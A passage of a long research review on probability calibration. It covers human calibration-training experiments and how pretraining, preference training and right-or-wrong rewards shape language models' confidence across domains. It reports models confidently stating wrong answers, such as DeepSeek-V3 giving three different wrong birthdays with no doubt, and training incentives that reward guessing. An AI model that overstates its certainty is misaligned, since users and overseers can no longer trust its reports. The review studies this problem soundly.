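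Stone and Opel tested whether learning about a subject also improves calibration. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked them for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Between two rounds of 100 slides, one group saw graphs of their own calibration and got advice about it, another heard a lecture on art history, and a third got no training.

Students who saw their own calibration became less overconfident on the hard slides, from 19 points to 11, but they didn't get significantly better at recognising the periods. The lecture raised accuracy on the hard slides from 57% to 71% and left overconfidence at about 18 points. On the easy slides, the lecture raised confidence more than accuracy, so overconfidence grew from 4 to 11 points. Someone who studies a new field may therefore become both more accurate and more overconfident.

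### From general knowledge to other subjects

Researchers tested all of this training in the same domain where it took place, or a similar one. Babadimas and colleagues tested whether training on general knowledge would help 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates with questions about their own field. Participants gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. One group then received a document that explained their results and encouraged wider ranges.

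In the trained group, the share of ranges that contained the right answer rose from 42% to about 60% on new general-knowledge questions. The improvement doesn't seem to have carried over to petroleum questions, where the trained group scored 50% and the untrained group did just as well. Comparing the trained group with its own first test would suggest that about half of the improvement carried over, but this comparison is less convincing because the trained group started from a slightly lower score than the untrained group. The experiment was an undergraduate project and was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

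This result is some evidence against the idea that training simply makes people less confident, since wider ranges should have helped with the petroleum questions too. The students may have applied the advice only to the kind of question they received it on. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that people think differently about a field they have studied, and so don't recognise that the same advice applies there. They propose testing this by reminding people to use their training.

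In other cases, general training did improve calibration in a different subject. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of generic training reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores, but the effect was small enough that the authors advised caution. They also estimated the effect by matching similar participants after the fact, so differences between the students could account for some of it.

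Babadimas and colleagues summarise a more mixed result from Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999). Training on general knowledge reduced overconfidence about eyewitness memory but didn't improve calibration or discrimination there. Overconfidence is an average, so it can fall while the individual probabilities remain just as wrong. For example, a witness might become less sure of accurate memories and stay just as sure of false ones.

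### Differences between people

Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own thinking metacognition. They distinguish a person's general level of confidence from their sensitivity to their own errors. Someone who is about 75% sure of most things has a stable level of confidence. AUROC measures sensitivity to errors.

People's general level of confidence seems to carry over between domains. Bornstein and Zickafoose found that people's confidence and accuracy were both stable across general knowledge and eyewitness memory. Stable confidence doesn't produce stable calibration unless accuracy is stable too.

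There is less reason to expect sensitivity to carry over, because it depends partly on knowing the subject. A traveller may know which of her guesses about European cities are shaky but not which of her guesses about Asian cities are. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's retest, people differed widely in how far their confidence followed difficulty. The ratio measuring this ranged from 0.04 to 0.68 among untrained people and from 0.45 to 0.73 among the researchers. Studying calibration may have made the researchers more sensitive, but they may also have been unusual to begin with, and they knew more of the answers. The retest covered a single domain, so it can't show whether they would be as sensitive elsewhere.

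Sensitivity to one's own errors is also different from skill at the task, though some measures don't separate the two. Stone and Opel give the example of a well-calibrated doctor who predicts the sex of newborns, giving a 75% chance of a boy in half the cases and 25% in the other half. Her forecasts help tell boys from girls, but she is always 75% sure of her prediction, so her confidence doesn't help tell her right predictions from her wrong ones. Stone and Opel measured how well students told art periods apart, so the lecture's benefit doesn't show that the students became better at spotting their own mistakes.

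Researchers can also look for a general skill by testing people whose work involves odds. Wagenaar and Keren (1985), in *Calibration of probability assessments by professional blackjack dealers*, compared dealers with statistical experts and lay people. Dealers see many hands finish within minutes, but casino rules largely fix how they play, so they seldom have to estimate a probability. People also choose these jobs, so a difference between the groups would be weaker evidence about learning than the result of a training experiment. Kelly and Mandel cite two other 1985 studies, by Keren and by Solomon and colleagues, as evidence that calibration doesn't easily generalise across tasks.

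### What to expect from a learner in a new domain

Even a perfectly rational person shouldn't always expect to be calibrated in a new domain. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) consider someone who gets no outcome feedback and sees no relevant difference between the questions in a set. They show that this person should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the questions as independent, meaning that learning they were right on one wouldn't change their confidence in their answers to the others.

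Questions in an unfamiliar domain are rarely independent in this sense. Suppose a person thinks her way of reasoning is equally likely to suit the new domain well, so that she gets 95% of answers right, or badly, so that she gets 65% right. Her confidence in each answer should be 80%. Over a long series of questions, that will be about 15 points too high or too low, and she can't know which without feedback. She should get about 19 of her first 20 answers right in the good case and 13 in the bad one, so if someone grades them, she will probably find out which case she is in.

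A single session of feedback greatly improved people's calibration on questions like those in the training, so the experiments don't fully support Kadane and Lichtenstein's suggestion that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. But their argument doesn't depend on any human weakness, so it applies to any learner that is unsure how well its methods suit a new domain.

Training will therefore probably help most on tasks with a similar format and difficulty. A general change in confidence may carry further, but it will worsen calibration where the learner was already calibrated or underconfident. The learner will usually need some graded answers from a new domain to be reliably calibrated there. These conclusions are tentative because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's two training experiments are more than 45 years old and trained only 24 people in total, and many of the later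 studies gave students an hour or less of training.

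## What feedback a language model gets, and what it predicts

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage scores the model differently. In pretraining, the model reads a huge collection of text and predicts each token from the ones before it, which produces a base model. Developers then train the base model on example conversations, and usually on human preferences and on tasks that a program can grade. Some of these stages reward accurate confidence and others ignore it or work against it, so a model can lose calibration it had earlier.

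### Pretraining

Feedback in pretraining is immediate and complete. After each prediction, the training program looks up the token that came next and computes a penalty called log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Suppose sentences that begin a certain way continue with "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30% of the time. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 70% and "snow" 30% has an average loss of 0.61, and a model that gives them 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.76.

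Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. If the probabilities of all the texts above some probability threshold were too high or too low overall, multiplying them by some common factor would reduce the loss, so a model trained to a minimum of the loss can't have such an error. The argument establishes calibration at one threshold at a time, which is a weaker requirement than a low ECE.

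In a multiple-choice test the whole answer is one token, so a model with calibrated token probabilities is also calibrated on its answers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's base model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, and that later training made its calibration significantly worse.

Most answers are longer and can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base models are also calibrated about what their answers mean. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the paper counted different wordings of the same answer as one. If 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", the model counted as 70% confident in Paris.

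Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the argument about tokens. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident in this sense, it could reduce its loss by making every wording of its top answer slightly less likely on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They also assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn. The adjustment should be easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer.

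The experiments fit this explanation well. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models, even very small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. One factual set contains questions chosen because they were hard for GPT models, so the result doesn't depend on easy questions.

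Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. A model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so the explanation no longer applies. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is 60%. If this happened on every problem, the model would be underconfident by 40 percentage points.

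Pretraining doesn't calibrate stated confidence in the same way. A model gets a low loss by predicting what a writer put next, and a writer who claims to be 90% sure may be right 70% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six base models about each option in multiple-choice questions. The average ECE was 0.10 when they took confidence from the token probability of "true", and 0.39 when the models wrote a percentage. The claim that base models are calibrated therefore applies to token probability and answer consistency, and is mostly false of stated confidence.

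Even token probabilities are calibrated to what people write rather than to what is true. If 70% of the texts on some subject repeat a misconception, a model that gives the misconception a 70% probability is perfectly calibrated on those texts. The good results on factual questions probably depend on most writers getting those facts right.

### Preference training

The next stage, training on example conversations, still uses log loss, but preference training doesn't. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a common variant, trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. In either case, the feedback measures how much someone likes an answer, which depends only partly on whether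 it is right.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models score answers higher just for expressing confidence. They took answers from a standard set of preferred and rejected responses and added a confidence score to each, either between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even if the answer was one of the rejected responses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces this kind of bias to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

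It is less clear how much this bias harms calibration in practice. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training worsens calibration, but in their tests of Llama 3, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. Rising accuracy explains some of that drop. On school mathematics problems that the model reasoned through, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and ECE added up to about 99% before training and 100% after, so the model's stated confidence must have been near 100% both times. Its AUROC stayed close to chance, so it hadn't become better at judging its answers.

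Preference training can also distort token probabilities. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched them would favour it 70% of the time, but preference training tends to push the model's rate well above that. They argue that the same effect occurs on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

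Xiao and colleagues measured ECEs of 14% to 20% in four open models after preference training. Fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers reduced them to 2% to 7%. The fine-tuning penalised the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer, so it restored the kind of feedback used in pretraining.

But they chose these four models for their poor calibration, and the official Llama 3.1 8B did fairly well in their tests. Their figures therefore don't show how much damage is typical. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also reports notable overconfidence after preference training, but it tests several of the same models.

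Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give a fairer estimate because they compared the base and released versions of six recent models on MMLU. The average ECE rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 in the released ones, and to 0.22 when the questions were in the usual chat format. The increase varied a lot between models. In the chat format, Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.06 to 0.11, while Gemma 3 4B went from 0.06 to 0.42. Accuracy improved in all six, so the extra calibration error can't have come from the questions becoming harder for the models.

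Developers put released models through several stages of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version that had also gone through preference training was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the version trained only on example conversations were better calibrated. This fits the idea that calibration worsens when training stops using a proper scoring rule, though the result covers only one family of models.

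### Checkable rewards and the incentive to guess

Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model typically gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This feedback is fast, clear and covers every answer, which should help a model learn calibration, but the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. An answer given with 30% confidence gets the same reward as the same answer given with 99% confidence.

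Right-or-wrong grading also rewards guessing. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average by answering and 0 by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Its answer consistency was the lowest possible, yet none of the replies expressed any doubt.

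The reward also directly affects how consistently a model answers. Suppose a model assigns one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and a right answer gets a reward of 1. If the model gives the answers in those proportions, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gives the likelier answer, its average reward is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, and anyone who uses consistency to measure its confidence will get 100% instead of the correct 60%. Preference training has the same effect when one answer reliably gets a higher score.

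Public benchmarks reinforce the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements. A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to keep a model guessing, even if its training could reward caution.

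Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model a confidence threshold t, giving 1 point for each right answer, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong one. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model with a 90% chance of being right then expects to score 0 by answering, the same as by abstaining, and a model with a 30% chance expects to lose 6 points. Giving t points for "I don't know", with no penalty for mistakes, creates the same incentive.

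*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewarding models for abstaining during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But with a single threshold, a model learns only which side of it an answer falls on, the same problem the physicians had when they used a cutoff to decide whom to treat.

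### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can instead depend on the exact probability the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the usual reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

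p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)².

A model gets the highest expected score by stating its actual chance of being right, because the last term is zero only when q = p. Choosing the most likely answer also maximizes the score, because p² increases with p. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.09 if it says 30%, and −0.27 if it says 90%.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Log loss couldn't replace the Brier score, even alongside the reward for correctness. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that the score has to be bounded, and log loss is unbounded.

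The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | AUROC, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
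|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the correctness reward scored as if it stated 100% confidence on every question. On the trained task, its ECE equaled its error rate, 37%, and its AUROC was at chance. That ECE was still lower than the base model's, but only because the trained model got more answers right. On the other tasks, where accuracy barely changed, its ECE was higher than the base model's.

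The Brier term nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also raised AUROC, so the model learned something about which answers were more likely to be wrong, as well as lowering its confidence in general. Calibration training in humans rarely improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, although Damani and colleagues also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. The same request reduced the ECE of the model trained without the Brier term only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

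*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small Qwen and Gemma models and found a similar pattern. Training with a correctness-only reward left the models more overconfident than training with a Brier term did, except in one model that often failed to format its answers as required. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so the size of the effect may differ in leading models.

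### Where the comparison with human experts breaks down

Slow feedback is a much smaller obstacle for a model than for a person. A model trained after an election can process a ten-year-old forecast of it and the result in the same week. Pretraining also provides far more feedback than a person could collect in a lifetime, so for common kinds of question there are mostly enough outcomes to reveal overconfidence.

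But reading about an outcome is different from having a forecast scored. When an old forecast appears in the training text, the model reduces its loss by predicting what the forecaster wrote, whether or not the forecast came true. When a later article reports the result, the model has to predict the article's wording, often after a headline that has already revealed the result. To give the model practice at forecasting, someone has to turn the historical record into questions, withhold later information, and score the model's probabilities.

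The written record also has the same gaps as human experience, since it doesn't include how a court would have decided a case that settled or what disease an untested patient had. A model trained on it can get feedback that is prompt and plentiful but as incomplete as the physicians' was.

After release, a model usually doesn't learn from being used. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that GPT-4 "does not learn from its experience". A person new to a field may learn from twenty graded answers that she is overconfident. A model can use corrections within a conversation, but it will be just as overconfident with the next user unless the developer trains it again. Kalai and colleagues contrast people, who learn to express uncertainty outside school, with models, which are always in "test-taking" mode.

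A model also inherits how confidently people wrote. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when models state their confidence, they imitate how people express certainty. People tend to write about things they think they know, and rarely write just to say that they don't know something. If models do imitate people in this way, their stated confidence should be better calibrated in fields where writers are well calibrated, such as weather forecasting, than in fields where writers are often overconfident, such as political commentary.

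The important features of a model's feedback are how much relevant text the model was trained on, whether its score depended on its confidence, and whether the people or programs judging its answers could tell if those answers were right.

### Five predictions

If a model is well calibrated only in domains where it got good feedback, these features should predict where its confidence is reliable. Two other views lead to different predictions. The general-skill view is that a model learns to judge its own accuracy in a way that works across subjects. The difficulty view is that a model is overconfident wherever it finds the questions hard, and that feedback explains little more about its calibration once accuracy is taken into account. Testing the difficulty view against the others usually requires comparing domains where the model is about equally accurate.

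1. **Base models are well calibrated where relevant text is plentiful, however long people had to wait for the outcomes.** Court rulings that took years should therefore cause no more trouble than football matches, if both are equally well documented. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument requires each kind of question to make up a reasonable share of the training text. The individual fact can be rare. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It can still be calibrated by spreading its probability over many dates. The general-skill view predicts equally good calibration on unusual kinds of question. The difficulty view predicts that any advantage of plentiful text disappears at equal accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration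 error among base models that answered directly, which is some evidence against the difficulty view, though they compared models within each dataset rather than one model across domains.

2. **Preference training does the most damage where raters can't check the answers.** A rater who can verify a sum will reject a confident mistake. A rater who can't verify a claim about a rare drug interaction has little to go on except how the answer sounds. The general-skill view predicts a similar shift in confidence everywhere, because preference training would change one shared habit. Preference collapse would also produce a fairly uniform shift, so the existing evidence that preference training causes overconfidence doesn't yet support this prediction. The difficulty view predicts the most overconfidence on hard questions, including hard sums that any rater with a calculator could check.

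3. **Confidence trained on checkable tasks fails on questions whose outcomes are late or disputed.** A model that learned from marked mathematics problems has had no feedback on how often its views about a merger or a contested diagnosis turn out to be right. The general-skill view predicts that most of the improvement carries over. The difficulty view predicts that it carries over to questions of similar difficulty, with overconfidence on harder ones and underconfidence on easier ones. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, training with the Brier term left an ECE of 0.21 on other tasks, about half the base model's error and seven times the error on the trained task. But all of those tasks had answers that a program could check, so they don't test this prediction directly.

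4. **Overconfidence grows as regularity falls.** Where the available cues predict little, accuracy drops, but a model without feedback on its confidence has no reason to lower it by the same amount. The general-skill view predicts that the model recognises weak cues and states lower probabilities. The difficulty view also predicts more overconfidence in irregular domains, because models get fewer answers right there. A fair test would compare an irregular domain with a regular one that is just as hard for the model, such as short-term share prices and difficult two-choice mathematics questions that it gets right 55% of the time. Only the feedback view predicts more overconfidence about the shares.

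5. **Training on recorded outcomes removes the penalty of delay.** Once a ten-year forecast has been resolved, a program can score a model's answer to it as quickly as an answer about yesterday's weather. A model trained this way, as researchers have done with forecasting questions, should be about as well calibrated on slow questions as on fast ones, provided the record contains enough of both and no later information leaks into the questions. The general-skill view predicts that confidence training on any subject would do nearly as well. The difficulty view predicts that long-range questions remain worse calibrated for as long as the model gets fewer of them right.

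## The view that calibration stays where it was trained

On this view, confidence training teaches a model how often it is right on particular kinds of question, which helps little on other kinds. A model trained on graded medical exam questions would be well calibrated on similar questions but no better calibrated than before on contract law. The petroleum engineering students showed a somewhat similar pattern, since practice on general knowledge did not improve their calibration on questions about their own field.

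Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, take a related position, applying Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked environments to language models. They argue that models do well in kind environments, where matching patterns is enough. Given an error message, for example, a model can suggest a fix that resembles the repairs in its training data. Their example of a wicked environment is a shopping chatbot whose customer leaves abruptly after seeing its recommendations. The chatbot can't tell whether the customer was dissatisfied, distracted or undecided, and it won't remember the episode in the next session. They don't think retraining would solve the problem, because training on new data tends to damage performance on old tasks and continuous retraining costs too much.

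Two employees of a company, aampe, make this argument without experiments and propose a different design for such systems. Their argument is also about skill rather than calibration. A chatbot that can't tell why a customer left could still say that it has a one-in-three chance of guessing the reason. Extending the argument to calibration requires a reason why a model would stay confident in unfamiliar domains, and recent experiments on small open models suggest one.

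### Tracking accuracy and tracking consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They penalized the models by the squared gap between predicted and actual accuracy, so the models got complete feedback that rewarded honest predictions. They kept whole topics out of the training data. In medicine, for example, they trained on 18 categories of question and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

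Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation on the held-out topics was 0.73. A correlation doesn't change if every prediction is 20 points too high, so the second figure measures discrimination more than calibration. The two figures also come from different formats, because the models wrote out their confidence before training, but afterwards the researchers used a probe, a small trained component that reads a number from the model's internal activity.

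Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option. They defined consistency as how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H = −Σ p log p is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities p are spread. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A model that puts 90% on one of four options and splits the rest evenly has a consistency of 0.69, so this scale gives lower numbers than simply counting how often the model repeats an answer.

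When a model favours a wrong answer, its consistency can be high even though its accuracy is low. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 95% has an accuracy of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.71. If it gives each option 50%, its accuracy is 0.5 and its consistency is 0. If it gives the right option only 5%, its accuracy is 0.05, but its consistency is 0.71 again. A graph of consistency against accuracy is therefore U-shaped.

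The trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had the same shape on the held-out medical questions. It was high where the model was nearly always right, lower where its accuracy was intermediate, and high again on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level with four options, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. Its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81).

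The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training data included additions and subtractions of the same size as well as larger multiplications. By comparison, ophthalmology is further from the other medical subjects.

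Two further tests support this explanation. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or academic subjects, their confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence resembled consistency more closely the further a question was from the most similar training questions, with a correlation of 0.49. The order of learning also fits, since confidence began to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. Outside arithmetic, it tracked accuracy only on the training questions themselves, as if the models had memorized which ones they got wrong.

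Arithmetic and medicine also differ in how predictable a model's mistakes are. Whether a small model can multiply two numbers probably depends a lot on how many digits they have, which is visible in the question. A model could learn that rule from examples and apply it to a new category of sums. An ophthalmology question has no such visible sign of whether the model knows the answer. Whether calibration transfers may therefore depend as much on how predictable the mistakes are as on how similar the questions are.

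The researchers also moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle. Confidence still followed consistency, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared, and distance no longer made much difference. The finding that confidence follows consistency is therefore the more robust of the two.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Yax and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a model has access only to what it has learned, not to the truth. It can be as confident in a false belief as in a true one, and may be unable to tell the two apart.

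Suppose someone asks a model the same question ten times, and it repeats a common misconception nine times and gives a different wrong answer once. By a simple count its consistency is 0.9, but its accuracy is zero. If its confidence matches its consistency, it will be about 90% sure of a wrong answer. Its consistency would be the same on a question it answered correctly nine times out of ten.

Grades can correct for this, but only in the domain they come from. Suppose the model has a favourite answer to each of 100 questions and gives it nine times in ten, and 80 of the favourites are right. Training on grades for these answers can teach the model to say 80% when it is this consistent, which makes it calibrated on questions like these. In a second domain the model is just as consistent, but only 50 of its 100 favourite answers are right. It will still say 80%, so it will be overconfident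 by 30 percentage points.

The size of the problem depends on how often a model's wrong answers match each other. They should match most often where many writers have made the same mistake or repeated something that is no longer true, as with popular misconceptions, medical advice that guidelines have reversed, and legal rules that a court has overturned. Incomplete feedback could have the same effect: a model that learned from medical texts with few unusual cases might consistently misdiagnose patients with unusual symptoms. When feedback is late, as with long-range political forecasts, conventional wisdom can also accumulate in print for years before anyone can refute it.

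When little has been written about a topic, a model's wrong answers should vary from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Many arithmetic mistakes should vary too, though a model that misapplies a rule the same way every time will be consistently wrong. Nobody has yet tested these predictions directly, since Yax and colleagues didn't sort the models' mistakes by cause.

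People may have the same weakness. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, who found that people's confidence in what they perceive follows their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point with their example of gossip from a single source.

### From academic subjects to medicine and law

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested whether calibration transfers between domains in two larger models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They trained each model on MMLU-Pro (college-level questions from 14 fields), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (general knowledge) together, then tested it on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning).

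Their training method used the kind of correction described above. They asked the model each question ten times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. They then calculated how often answers that consistent were right in the question's dataset, and trained the model to state roughly that figure as its confidence. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, an answer given eight times in ten might be right only 35% of the time, so the model would learn to say about 35%.

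The correction improved calibration much more than discrimination. When GPT-4.1 mini was trained on MMLU-Pro to state its uncorrected consistency, its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.65. With the correction, its ECE was 0.05 and its AUROC was 0.68. The correction needed also varied between datasets. Before any training, the model's consistency had an ECE of 0.29 on MMLU-Pro and 0.27 on GSM8K, but only 0.08 on TriviaQA. This would be expected if consistency helps rank answers in every domain but the same level of consistency corresponds to a different accuracy in each. The model also got more of the trivia questions right, so difficulty could account for some of the variation.

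The table shows each measure before and after training on the three datasets together.

| Test set | In training? | GPT-4.1 mini, ECE | GPT-4.1 mini, AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B, ECE | Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.71 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
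| TruthfulQA | No | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| MetaMedQA | No | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| LegalBench | No | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

GPT-4.1 mini's results fit the view fairly well. After training, its ECE was between 0.04 and 0.08 on the familiar datasets and between 0.18 and 0.20 on the new ones. Llama's fit it less well, because its ECE on medicine and law fell almost to the level of the datasets it had trained on.

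The size of the improvements is a poor guide here. Steyvers and colleagues left out many of the questions that a model always answered the same way, which made the three training datasets harder. GPT-4.1 mini got 46% of all the GSM8K questions right but only about 21% of those in the test sample. It therefore started out very overconfident on GSM8K and had more room to improve there than on TruthfulQA, where its ECE was only 0.10 to begin with.

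Calibration on TruthfulQA got worse in both models, so the training failed to transfer, but ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Only overconfidence would suggest that the models were confidently repeating the common misconceptions that make up this dataset. GPT-4.1 mini may instead have become too cautious. It got about 80% of TruthfulQA right and only 20% to 50% of the questions in the other three samples, and training on so many mistakes may have made it underconfident, as happened to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers on easier questions.

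The researchers also trained models on one dataset at a time. After GPT-4.1 mini had trained only on MMLU-Pro, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.04, lower than the 0.08 it reached after training on trivia. After training only on trivia, the model was poorly calibrated on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.38 on GSM8K, compared with 0.04 after training on mathematics. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trivia set had 800 training questions and the others had 2,000. Training on trivia also cut the model's accuracy in mathematics from 21% to 6%, which would make it more overconfident even if its confidence stayed the same.

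Someone who thinks calibration is local could reply that MMLU-Pro covers so many fields that trivia was never far from the training data. That may be right, but researchers can only test the view if they define "far" without relying on whether the transfer worked. They could use Yax and colleagues' distance measure, as long as they applied it before looking at the results.

Calibration training also failed to transfer between ways of expressing confidence. Steyvers and colleagues trained some models to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This training didn't improve the numerical confidence GPT-4.1 mini stated for single answers on the three new datasets, as it should have if the model had a single sense of its own accuracy. Training on stated confidence didn't improve its comparisons either. Training on both together gave it a lower ECE on the new datasets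 than training on stated confidence alone, so the failure may come more from narrow training than from a fixed limit of the model.

### Reasoning and retrieval

*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a sharper boundary between two families of tasks, those that require reasoning and those in which a model has to find or copy information. Confidence training transferred between tasks within each family, but training across the two families made both calibration and accuracy worse.

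The proposed explanation is that confidence means different things in the two families. In problem solving, the uncertainty is about whether the reasoning holds, while in lookup it is about whether the model has found the right passage. After the researchers trained models to treat these as separate kinds of uncertainty, confidence training transferred between the families again.

This supports the view that calibration is local, but fits less well with the idea that feedback determines where calibration holds. The boundary lies between types of task, and a program can usually grade both. The change that restored transfer was simple, which also suggests that the models already had most of the information they needed and had been reducing it to one number.

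Damani and colleagues' experiment seems to conflict with this result, because training on questions about passages also improved calibration on tasks that included mathematics. But their questions involved some reasoning, and they used reinforcement learning, whereas *Confidence is Not Universal* restored transfer with supervised training. The boundary between the families may depend on these differences.

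### Cutoffs and probes in new settings

Confidence cutoffs are a more practical test of the same view, because many systems would use confidence to decide whether a model should answer or abstain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* includes cases in which a transferred cutoff was too lenient, as well as the overly strict cutoffs described earlier.

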